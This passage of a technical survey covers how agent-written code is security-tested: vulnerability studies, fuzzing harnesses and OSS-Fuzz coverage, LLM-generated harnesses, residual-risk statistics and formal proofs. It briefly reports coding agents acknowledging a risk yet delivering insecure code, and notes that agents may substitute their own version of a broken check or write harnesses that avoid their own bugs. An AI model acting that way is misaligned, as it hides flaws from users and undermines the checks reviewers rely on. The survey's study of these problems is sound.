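Benchmarks contain only the flaws their designers thought to test for, so Deng and colleagues' study offers a better view of the mix of flaws in real applications. Four AI auditors read the code of the 200 applications, another agent tried to confirm each suspected flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed what remained. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one.

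The table sorts these vulnerabilities by what would reveal most of them. The sorting is approximate, because each category mixes several kinds of flaw.

| Category | Share of flaws | What would reveal most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled exceptions | 3.5% | A crash or server error, unless the code hides it |
| Injection (input that runs as code or as a database command) | 16.8% | A generic rule, tested with attack inputs |
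| Cryptographic failures | 9.4% | A generic rule, often with a look at stored data or source code |
| Misconfiguration, outdated or exposed components, logging and data integrity | 21.7% | Generic rules, often applied to settings and files |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | A generic rule for wrong passwords, an application-specific one for which pages need a login |
| Broken access control and insecure design | 33.8% | An application-specific rule |

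Crashes would reveal somewhat more than the 3.5% suggests. For example, a stray quotation mark in a search box can break a vulnerable database command and cause a server error, which leads a tester to an injection flaw. But a fuzzer that detects only crashes would still miss most of these vulnerabilities. Generic rules, which can be written once and reused across many projects, cover about half of them. At least a third of the vulnerabilities depend on what a particular application is supposed to allow.

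These shares apply to web applications written mostly in memory-safe languages, and a collection of C libraries would have many more memory errors. The study did not include a comparable group of human-written applications, so it does not show that agents make these mistakes more often than people do. In 55.5% of cases, the agent violated a necessary security requirement that the user had not stated.

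Agents introduce fewer flaws when the prompt states a general requirement. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which agents had introduced 70 of the flaws and gave the same tasks to GPT-5.6 models. With a short prompt, the mid-sized model reintroduced the flaw in 26% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11%, but a larger model did no better than the mid-sized one. In a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. The same task with the same settings sometimes produced secure code and sometimes insecure code, so testers cannot assume that a good result on one change will carry over to the next.

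### Who states the rules

Models can already write many of the tests. The pipeline that von Arx and colleagues built for AutoBaxBench accepts an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of an application and fails against a repaired one. The pipeline cut the human work per application from about three hours to 15 minutes. The researchers inspected 71 exploits it wrote for BaxBench's applications and found only one that was unsound. Together, the new exploits flagged more than twice as many solutions as the original exploits written by experts.

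The machine-written tests missed 164 insecure solutions that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored in plain text. A site that stores passwords this way accepts and rejects the same logins as a secure one, so a test has to inspect the database to find the flaw. Both the experts' and the machine-written tests for resource exhaustion often raised false alarms, because the specifications did not define how much data an application had to handle.

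AutoBaxBuilder also starts by writing a detailed specification, which most projects lack. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that checking code against specifications still requires people to confirm the specification and resolve unclear cases. Developers who accept every change without reading it are unlikely to do this carefully. Livshits would rather prevent models from generating insecure code, for example by forcing them to insert bounds checks and sanitize any text that goes into a web page. That could work for generic rules, but not for application-specific ones such as who is allowed to read an invoice.

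Access rules are much shorter than the code that implements them. Suppose a service has 40 functions and four kinds of user: visitors, customers who own the item, other customers, and staff. A table of which users may call which functions has 160 yes-or-no entries, and each new function adds four. An agent can draft the table, a person can check it in minutes, and a program can then test every entry with one account of each kind. These tests would have caught the invoice flaw, but they would not show that a customer can apply the same discount code twice.

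## Keeping fuzzers connected to new code

Even with a perfect oracle, a fuzzer finds nothing in a new function that its harnesses never reach.

### What a harness has to do

A harness receives an array of bytes from the fuzzer. It has to turn them into the arguments the code under test expects, call the right functions in the right order, handle ordinary errors and release any memory it used before the next input arrives.

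Suppose an agent extends the program that contains `read_name` with a function that deletes a name from a database. The old harness passes messages to `read_name` and never opens a database, so the new function needs its own harness:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct db *d = db_open_temporary();
    char *name = malloc(size + 1);
    memcpy(name, data, size);
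    name[size] = '\0';              // mark where the name ends
    db_delete_name(d, name);        // the new function
    free(name);
    db_close(d);
    return 0;
}
```

If the harness doesn't mark where the name ends, `db_delete_name` reads past the buffer and AddressSanitizer reports a memory error. The report looks genuine, but the mistake is in the harness, and false crashes like this waste people's time.

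Another, less obvious fault is that this harness never adds names to the database, so it only tests deleting a name that isn't there.

Some new features don't need a new harness. For example, if an agent adds support for another kind of color table to an image decoder, the existing harness can reach that code once the fuzzer produces a file with such a table. A feature usually needs a new harness when it has its own entry point, is off by default, or works only after some setup.

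### The OSS-Fuzz cycle

Google's *Architecture* describes how OSS-Fuzz turns a harness into bug reports. A maintainer or volunteer writes the harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz builds the current version of the project, normally every day, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes it, starting from inputs saved by earlier runs. When an input causes a failure, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug is a duplicate, shortens the input and searches older builds for the change that introduced the bug. It then files a report and notifies the maintainers. After someone fixes the bug, ClusterFuzz verifies the fix and closes the report. The report becomes public when the fix is verified or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

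People write the harnesses, keep the build working and fix the bugs. No step in the fuzzing cycle requires anyone to write a harness for new code.

### How much new code the fuzzers run

Shirai and colleagues analyzed 61,444 bugs and almost a million builds from 559 OSS-Fuzz projects. For the 312 projects with enough data, they also measured each project's patch coverage by comparing the lines developers had changed with the daily coverage reports.

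| Language | Projects | Median patch coverage | Median days to detection | Median share of reproducible crashes | Most common crash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78 | below 10% | 7.0 | about 85% | resource management (48.6%) |
| C++ | 264 | below 10% | 9.5 | about 90% | resource management (50.7%) |
| Go | 74 | 30.2% | no figure | about 50% | mixed |
| Java | 67 | below 10% | 2.8 | about 85% | control flow (50.2%) |
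| Python | 41 | 22.9% | 26.8 | about 85% | control flow (79.0%) |
| Rust | 35 | below 10% | 3.9 | 98.8% | control flow (47.0%) |

Resource management here includes buffer overflows, timeouts and running out of memory, while control flow includes failed assertions and stack overflows.

In a typical C, C++, Java or Rust project, fuzzers run fewer than one in ten changed lines. If an agent changes 200 lines and the fuzzers run 20 of them, the other 180 have had no dynamic check. If bugs were spread evenly over the lines, even a perfect oracle would miss 90% of the bugs. A fuzzer may reach some of the remaining lines later as its corpus grows. However, coverage across all projects is probably lower than the study found, because it included only projects in which fuzzing had found at least ten bugs, and this leaves out many of the projects with the weakest harnesses.

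Reviewers can therefore learn little about a change from a clean fuzzing result without knowing the patch coverage. A project could give a reviewer a list of the changed lines that no fuzzer ran, but at current coverage levels the reviewer would still have to read almost the whole change. Shirai and colleagues suggest directed fuzzing, which favors inputs that get closer to the changed lines. This can help only when a harness can reach those lines.

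The detection times run from the first build containing a bug to the bug report. They leave out bugs that fuzzers never found, which makes them look shorter. They also depend heavily on the method, since two earlier studies that Shirai and colleagues cite reported medians of 5 and 324 days. Even a week is a long time when agents merge code every day, because other changes may already depend on the faulty code. Python has fairly high patch coverage but by far the slowest detection, which fits the earlier point that running a line is not the same as testing it.

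Reproducibility affects how much human time a report takes. In the median Go project, about half the crashes do not recur reliably when someone replays the input, which makes them much harder to debug. Severity also varies, with OSS-Fuzz classing 46% of the Java bugs as vulnerabilities, nearly all of medium severity, compared with less than 10% of the Rust bugs. The projects differ in age, size and purpose as well as language, so language may not cause these differences.

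### Three audits of fuzzed projects

GitHub describes three projects in which serious flaws survived years of continuous fuzzing. The first is GStreamer, which Ubuntu uses to open media files and to generate their thumbnails when someone opens a folder. It had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL has 139 harnesses, and those for the compression library bzip2 cover 93% of its code.

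Poppler, the PDF library, looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Evince, the document viewer that uses Poppler on Ubuntu, also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build did not include DjVuLibre, and the same researcher found a flaw in it that let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file. A coding agent can add a library like this by changing one line. Patch coverage for that change could be 100% even though it brings thousands of lines of unfuzzed code into the product.

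The third project, Exiv2, reads and writes the metadata in photos. Its maintainers enrolled it in 2021, and fuzzing found several vulnerabilities, but researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. According to GitHub, this is because testers concentrate on code that reads files, since attackers supply the files, and neglect the code that writes them. But many services convert images automatically, so an attacker can often reach the writing code too.

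GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90% coverage before trying anything more advanced. This requires harnesses for the less obvious functions and sometimes deliberate faults, such as a failed memory allocation, to make the error-handling code run. GitHub warns that some developers stop thinking about fuzzing once they have enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, even when their project no longer builds and isn't being tested.

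### How harnesses age

Old harnesses degrade less than these cases suggest. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2026) tracked 9,609 harness versions in 342 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz between 2016 and 2024. Harnesses that nobody updated lost only a little coverage on average, and fuzzers kept finding bugs at a fairly steady rate per changed line. About 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

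This can happen even when patch coverage is very low. Suppose fuzzers cover 100,000 lines of a 200,000-line project, or 50%. If an agent adds 10,000 lines and the fuzzers run none of them, patch coverage is zero, but total coverage falls only to 47.6%. Most projects in the study are also mature and add few features. Agents can add features much faster, so the harnesses in a project that relies on agents may fall behind sooner.

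The averages also exclude harnesses that stopped building. About 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. Partial build failures are harder to notice than complete ones. In late 2022, OpenSSL stopped compiling in curl's fuzzing setup. Some of curl's harnesses still built, so fuzzing continued, but it was ineffective for about a year, until a fix in early 2024.

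Coverage figures can be misleadingly low or high. Reported coverage for one project with 255 lines of code fell by 93% when the report began to include 42,000 lines from outside libraries. A good set of sample files can keep coverage at 80% even if a checksum makes the program reject every input the fuzzer creates.

Görz and colleagues added warnings about such problems to Fuzz Introspector, a tool that reports on the state of OSS-Fuzz harnesses. A warning appears when a harness disappears or when coverage drops more than 5% below its highest level in the past 30 days. By the end of July 2025, 38 of 179 projects had at least one warning. Low coverage was a larger problem, with 1,665 of 1,957 harnesses below 30%, the level at which the tool considers a fuzzer blocked. Maintainers still have to visit the tool's website to see the warnings and coverage data.

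Updating harnesses seems worthwhile. Coverage barely changed in the week after an update, but fuzzers found more bugs per changed line. In an earlier version of the study with a somewhat different sample, Görz and colleagues (2025) found one bug per 14,474 changed lines in projects with less than 35% coverage and one per 3,985 in projects with higher coverage. The low-coverage projects probably had more bugs that their weaker harnesses missed.

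### Harnesses written by language models

Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz in 2023. As Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) explains, the model receives the source code of a function and its callers, drafts a harness and corrects it using the compiler's error messages. A short trial run exposes obvious mistakes before the real fuzzing starts. By November 2024, these harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage in 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, out of reach of the existing harnesses. Another was in a function that a human-written harness was already fuzzing.

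Google published no rate of false crashes, but it described one. A harness for the compression library Snappy freed some data while a list still pointed to it, and AddressSanitizer reported a use of freed memory. The model correctly identified the harness as the cause, but Google was not yet confident enough in the model's judgment to do without human review.

Later work shows how common such mistakes are. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes from a system called HarnessAgent. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness called internal functions without the necessary setup or with arguments that made no sense. *FuzzAgent* (2026) found that between 94% and almost 100% of the crashes from three earlier systems were false. FuzzAgent checks each crash against the library's documentation before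 it reports a bug. Of the 128 crashes it judged real, 102 proved to be real, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, try to catch harness mistakes before fuzzing begins. Their system, QuartetFuzz, studies how real programs call a function, writes a harness, and then tests it with inputs designed to expose the harness's own bugs. This stopped 44 false crashes from being reported. On 100 functions that had good human-written harnesses, QuartetFuzz matched their coverage and exceeded that of Google's system by about seven to eight percentage points.

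The researchers sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two, and 11 were still open. The false-alarm rate is 6% among the settled reports and would be 31% overall if all the open ones turned out to be wrong.

Sheng and colleagues also checked 586 harnesses that experienced developers had written and that were already running on OSS-Fuzz. They found faults in 53, and maintainers have confirmed 45 of these. Faulty harnesses can hide real bugs as well as produce false ones. One harness for OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order, and correcting it exposed a memory error that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years.

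False reports have already made some projects wary of these tools. Of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects contacted about harnesses written with AI, 58% never replied and 10% refused outright. Those that answered were mainly concerned about the number of false reports they had received from earlier automated tools.

*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes fuzzlab, a research prototype that automates more of the fuzzing process. Fuzzlab ranks a project's functions by how likely they are to contain a bug. A language model writes harnesses for the riskiest functions and rewrites any harness that crashes immediately or soon stops reaching new code. The model also sorts the crashes and drafts the bug reports.

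In 21 days on 50 open-source projects, fuzzlab reduced more than 100,000 crashes to 696 distinct ones. It classed 550 as real and 141 as false, a false rate of about 20% among those with a verdict. That rate depends largely on the model's own judgment, so it is weaker evidence than a maintainer's confirmation. Some findings were certainly real, including a flaw in ModSecurity, a web firewall, that let anyone halt a server process by sending a request with an empty field. The same faulty pattern appeared in three files, apparently because somebody had copied it.

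Even a perfect version of fuzzlab would leave people with crashes to examine and fix. If each of the 550 took half an hour, they would take 275 hours in total, or about 13 hours for every day of the run.

### Better inputs for the same harness

A good harness is not always enough to find a vulnerability. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defense research agency DARPA, built a system called Gondar for finding vulnerabilities in Java programs. Its agents write inputs for existing harnesses. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* compares Gondar with the ordinary Java fuzzer Jazzer on 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 projects.

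Jazzer triggered eight of the vulnerabilities with 3 cores and 12 hours per target. With 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, it triggered the same eight. On half the targets, it reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes. Jazzer never reached 46% of the vulnerabilities, and it reached another 39% without triggering them. Many required an input with a precise structure, such as a valid archive containing a file path that gets past the program's checks.

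Gondar first looks for calls to dangerous operations, such as running a system command. One agent reads the code that leads to such a call and writes inputs to reach it, and another tries to turn those inputs into a working attack. Jazzer runs at the same time and mutates the agents' inputs. The best version triggered 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities, including seven that neither the agents nor the fuzzer could trigger alone. With the cheap open-weight model GLM-5, Gondar triggered 35 for $392, while the large Jazzer run cost $3,264. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that Gondar at least tripled Jazzer's total with every model tested. The comparison counts only known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure the rate of false crashes.

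*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to save machine time, designed specifically for AI-generated code. A language model reads the description of a programming task and writes a harness that keeps inputs within the stated limits. The harness checks for crashes, endless loops, integer overflows and outputs that change from run to run. A second component estimates how likely each program is to be faulty, so that SAFuzz can skip the safest programs and spend more time on the riskiest.

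The test set had 576 short Java programs, of which 336 were faulty. Fuzzing all of them found 245 of the faulty programs in 337 minutes. SAFuzz found 226 in 141 minutes, which is 19 fewer in 58% less time. The published accuracy figures imply that SAFuzz wrongly flagged about 12 of the 240 correct programs, compared with 43 when every program was fuzzed. Adding unit tests written by a model raised the number of faulty programs found to 267, because the unit tests caught wrong answers that the fuzzer's oracles could not.

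These results may not carry over to ordinary software. The programs solve contest problems with exact specifications, and half the prompts were written to steer the model toward a bug. Yang and colleagues say their risk predictor would need new training data for other kinds of code.

### Machine time and harness quality

Suppose a large company's agents make 10,000 changes a day and each one gets 15 minutes of fuzzing on one core. Shirai and colleagues cite research in which sessions of that length already found critical bugs. The computing required is:

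10,000 × 15 = 150,000 core-minutes a day

150,000 / 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 104 cores

So 104 cores running constantly would be enough. Team Atlanta's large Jazzer run used about 7.2 years of processor time, which works out at roughly five cents per core-hour. At that price, fuzzing all 10,000 changes would cost about $130 a day, or 1.3 cents per change. Running every change through ten harnesses and three sanitizer builds would require about 3,100 cores and $3,900 a day, still only 39 cents per change. Compiling would add to the cost, and for large projects it could take longer than the fuzzing.

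False crashes can take up far more time. Suppose one in 50 of 10,000 daily changes leads to a real crash, which is close to Shirai and colleagues' median rate per build, and a person spends 20 minutes on each report. Reviewing the 200 real crashes then takes 67 hours a day. If 20% of all reports are false, as with FuzzAgent, there are 250 reports, which take 83 hours, or about ten people's working days. If 94% are false, there are about 3,300 reports, which would occupy nearly 140 people full time.

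For most projects, the quality of harnesses and inputs limits fuzzing much more than machine time does. Models can now write harnesses quickly, and SAFuzz produced most of its harnesses in under 20 seconds each. A project could therefore require a harness with every change that adds an entry point, and reject the change if the harness does not run the new lines. The agent that wrote the code is the obvious choice to write the harness, but it could write one that avoids its own bugs.

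## What a fuzzing run without failures shows

Most fuzzing runs on a new change end without a failure. How far a reviewer should trust that result depends on how many inputs the fuzzer tried and how it chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a tester generates, and the inputs are independent. The chance that *n* inputs in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

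(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a program that passes 1,000 tests without a failure has a failure rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on how likely a bug was before the tests began, so it is not necessarily 95%.

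Regehr ran about 200,000 tests from each of two generators on the repaired version of Claude's C compiler, and none failed. For each generator, the rule gives a failure rate of at most 1.5 in 100,000 generated programs.

The bound does not carry over to programs that people write, because *p* is a share of the generator's programs. Suppose the compiler mishandles a feature that one in ten real programs uses and neither generator ever produces. The compiler could then be wrong on a tenth of real programs even after 200 billion clean tests. The real failure rate could also be lower than the bound, since random programs are full of strange arithmetic that few people would write.

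The tests also have to be independent. The five million clean runs of the faulty line in FFmpeg may come from only about 600 video frames. If so, the upper bound on the failure rate is one frame in 200. Five million independent runs would have given a bound of 0.6 failures per million runs.

The rule bounds the rate of only those failures that the oracle recognizes. If an oracle detects one in ten wrong results, the bound on the rate of wrong results rises to 30/*n*. If it detects none, as with the shop function that shows customers each other's invoices, clean tests give no bound, however many are run.

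A clean run is weaker evidence when it comes after many attempts. A program whose failure rate is 3/*n* has a 5% chance of passing *n* tests by luck. If an agent submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Regehr's Csmith result avoids this problem because the repaired compiler passed on its first overnight run.

For security, even a very low failure rate may not be enough. The web server described earlier crashes on one padding value in 4.3 billion, but an attacker who has read the code can send that value on the first try.

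### The chance that the next input shows something new

The rule of three uses only the number of tests. Suppose two fuzzers have each run a million inputs without a failure. One still finds a new path through the program every minute, while the other has found none for days. The first seems more likely to find a bug soon, but the rule gives both the same bound.

*STADS* (2018) addresses this by treating software testing like an ecological survey. An ecologist who keeps catching new species of beetle can infer that many others remain uncaught, and a tester can reason the same way about new program behavior. The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies to fuzzing runs that have found no vulnerabilities.

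Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000 random inputs, which took these paths:

| Path | Inputs that took it |
|---|---|
| A | 700 |
| B | 250 |
| C | 40 |
| D | 6 |
| E, F, G and H | 1 each |

Four paths occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is the number of these singletons divided by the number of inputs:

4 / 1,000 = 0.4%

To see why, we can treat one of the 1,000 inputs as if it had not run yet. Its path would be new compared with the other 999 only if that path was E, F, G or H. Four of the 1,000 inputs took one of those paths, and the next input should behave much like the earlier ones.

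Residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. A first failure would count as something new, so the residual risk cannot be higher than the chance of seeing something new, which is about 0.4% here.

The rule of three also gives 0.3% for this run, so the Good-Turing estimate adds little. It becomes more useful as the run continues. If only one singleton remains after 10,000 inputs, the estimate falls to 0.01%, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three. However, the Good-Turing figure is a best guess with no margin of error, and it is very uncertain when based on one singleton.

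Real fuzzers record many edges per run, which makes the estimate less reliable. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. After 99 runs, there are four singletons and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters a rarely used part of the program and covers about 1,000 new pieces of code, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21. That is a reasonable guess at the number of new pieces of code per input, but it can't be used as a probability because it is greater than 1.

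Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. In their example, three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stops once the estimated risk falls below a chosen level would waste about seven times as much time with Good-Turing as with this method.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using such estimates in security certificates, with a certifier setting the highest residual risk it will accept. A project could set a similar limit for agents' changes and keep fuzzing each change until the estimate falls below it.

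### Why guided fuzzers bias the estimate

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it creates new inputs by mutating earlier ones that reached new code, so the distribution changes during the run.

In Little CMS, for example, a random guess is about 17 million times more likely to pass the "acsp" check once the fuzzer has saved a file with the first three letters right. A calculation based on earlier inputs would miss most of this increase.

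The fuzzer also removes the singletons that the estimate depends on. Suppose the fuzzer in the example above saves the input that took path E and mutates it 300 times. Many of the mutated inputs take path E again, so E is no longer a singleton and the estimate falls. But the chance of finding new code beyond E rises, because the fuzzer is now mutating an input that already reaches E.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz examined this bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (ESEC/FSE 2021). They found that existing estimators substantially underestimate the residual risk of guided fuzzing, so a tester who relies on them may stop much too early. Lee and Böhme found that Good-Turing overestimates the risk when the inputs are random. The two errors could partly cancel out, but a tester can't know whether they do.

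The bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer, because the fuzzer changes its corpus less often. In *STADS*, the bias was obvious during the first 48 hours of one AFL run but decreased over time. A short run on a new change is therefore likely to give a particularly unreliable estimate. Lee and Böhme's method also helps with guided fuzzers, where its errors are up to ten times smaller than Good-Turing's.

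Even an unbiased estimate applies only to inputs this fuzzer can produce through this harness. If a faulty harness rejects every input in the same way, the singletons soon disappear and the estimated risk falls to zero. Comparing the code the fuzzer has reached with the code it could reach would expose such a fault. However, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable.

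*Assurances in Software Testing* defines residual risk against an attacker whose fuzzer and computing resources are no better than the tester's. Real attackers may have better tools. According to Borgolte, modern fuzzers stop reaching new code after about 48 hours. A low risk estimate from such a fuzzer would not have applied to an attacker who used StorFuzz to find the bugs that the tester's fuzzer missed.

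### Why each new bug costs more

A project can always extend a clean run by adding machines. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Falk found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers a program's most common bug, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Each bug takes about twice as many inputs to find as the one before. If one machine finds 10 bugs in a day, two machines find about 11, four find about 12, and finding 20 in a day takes about 1,024 machines.

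This model assumes that the program and the fuzzer stay the same, that the machines share the work without losing efficiency, and that the bugs range from common to extremely rare. If the remaining bugs were all about equally rare, doubling the machines would at first nearly double the number found. A better fuzzer, harness or set of starting inputs can make a rare bug easy to find, as Team Atlanta's agents showed in Java programs.

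Under the same model, a program's failure rate falls much faster than its number of bugs. Running ten times as many clean tests cuts the rule-of-three bound by 90%, but the extra tests would be expected to find only three or four more bugs. The lower failure rate benefits users whose inputs are random, but an attacker needs only one remaining bug.

Coverage shows similar diminishing returns. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues suggest stopping a run when it finds new code too slowly, for example fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. For a project with many agents, this would free machines to test newer changes, where common bugs are more likely to remain.

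### What a million fuzzing sessions found

The history of OSS-Fuzz shows how often clean runs come before another bug. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group that measured patch coverage, analyzed about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. Most projects have one session a day, typically lasting around ten minutes.

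Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in their first session and in 20% in their second. The share first fell below 5% in the 26th session, to 4.90%. After that, the median was 2.19%, and the share trended slightly downward over more than 2,000 further sessions. These figures include only bugs that developers later fixed, so fuzzers probably detected somewhat more.

At 2.19% per session, a project fuzzed daily would have about eight sessions a year that find a bug, and about an 86% chance of finding none in a given week. A clean week is therefore normal even for a project where fuzzing will soon find another bug. These numbers are rough because projects differ a lot.

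The bugs from the first session were already in the code when the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Many of the later ones probably came from new code, since Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. If the code had not changed, the detection rate should have kept falling as the fuzzers found the easier bugs. Years of fuzzing are therefore good evidence about old code but weak evidence about a function that an agent has just added.

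The researchers also compared coverage before and after each session. The last column of this table is a rough estimate that combines their figures with the later detection rate of 2.19%.

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none | Estimated chance of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.3% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% | 0.7% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% | 3.3% |

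Sessions in which coverage rose or fell were more likely to find a bug than sessions in which it stayed the same. Shirai and colleagues think decreases mostly follow large changes to the code, which can also introduce bugs. When coverage stays the same, the session may have only repeated old tests, which is another reason to check patch coverage. The comparison uses only the 11% of bug reports that the researchers could match to the exact version of the code.

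More sessions did not reliably increase coverage within a project. Median coverage across all projects rose almost steadily with the number of sessions (correlation 0.96). But the median correlation within individual projects was 0.006, so part of the overall rise may reflect which projects had been on OSS-Fuzz longest. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the correlation was −0.99, because the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzers ran stayed almost constant.

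### Sampling compared with proof

3/*n* never reaches zero, however long a clean run lasts. Formal verification can rule out a kind of failure by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every allowed input. This was impractical for most software because it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

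The researchers turned each of the libraries' existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses into a formal statement that no input makes the program fail. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 harnesses, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

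The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

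The 64 MB limit is large, and an FFmpeg frame with 65,536 slices could fit within it. But the limit still excludes some known kinds of bugs, such as the integer overflow in libxml2, which takes an input of more than 2 GB.

The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, and they assume a fixed amount of memory. The model leaves out data races, dynamically loaded libraries and faulty hardware. Versions for other processors need their own proofs, because the compiler produces different machine code for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the full behavior of one x86 program on Linux, so proofs for other x86 programs may follow.

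A proof is also only as useful as its specification. The earlier harness for `db_delete_name` never adds a name to the database, so a proof based on it would cover only the deletion of names that are not there. A proof that the shop's invoice function never crashes could be valid even if customers could still read each other's invoices. In terms of the two conditions for catching a bug, a proof removes the problem of a small *p*, but *q* is still zero for any failure that the specification leaves out.

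Proving code against a more detailed specification can rule out wrong answers too. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Few programs have such a standard, and new features written by an agent almost never do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a verification company, so they benefit if customers agree, but the Anthropic project supports their point. That project could move quickly partly because people had already written the harnesses. Tolmach and Klaus also discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe a software toolkit in a formal language and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to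 find bugs, but it does not show that the rest of the toolkit is correct.

Fuzzing can help check the specification itself. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. That description could have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

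## When the coding agent is corrected by the same checks

A coding agent usually checks its code while it is still writing it. It compiles the code, runs the tests and perhaps a fuzzer, reads any error messages, and edits the code until everything passes. According to Meta (2025), repairing a crash found by a fuzzer requires analyzing the crash and the surrounding code, finding the root cause, patching it and verifying the fix. An agent can attempt all four steps without a person.

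This loop helps agents write better code, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence that the code is sound, because the agent kept editing until it got one.

### What agents gain from the loop

Regehr wants the coding agent's feedback loop to include fuzzers and sanitizers from the start, since one fuzzer does the work of a vast collection of test cases. Checks can cover speed as well as correctness. Claude's C compiler has elaborate optimization passes that hardly improve the code it generates, and Regehr guesses that an automatic count of executed instructions would have led Claude to do better.

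Agents learn most from checks that are fast, repeatable and specific. Sanitizer reports are specific because they give the line where the error occurred, although the mistake that caused it may be elsewhere. Fuzzers are harder for agents to use because they run until stopped. Regehr finds that agents either stop slow tools too early or wait for tools that will never finish. Setting a time limit avoids both problems. Agents may also write their own replacement for a tool that is missing or broken, so a project should confirm that its chosen check is the one that ran.

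Regehr's experiment with Codex shows how well the loop can work with two opposing checks. Codex wrote compiler routines under one check for soundness (never being wrong) and another for precision. One use of such routines is known-bits analysis, which works out which bits of a value are certain before a program runs. Suppose *x* is an even four-bit number, so its last bit is 0, and nothing is known about *y*. The compiler has to work out what is certain about *x* AND *y*, which has a 1 only where both numbers have a 1.

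| Routine's answer | Always true? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
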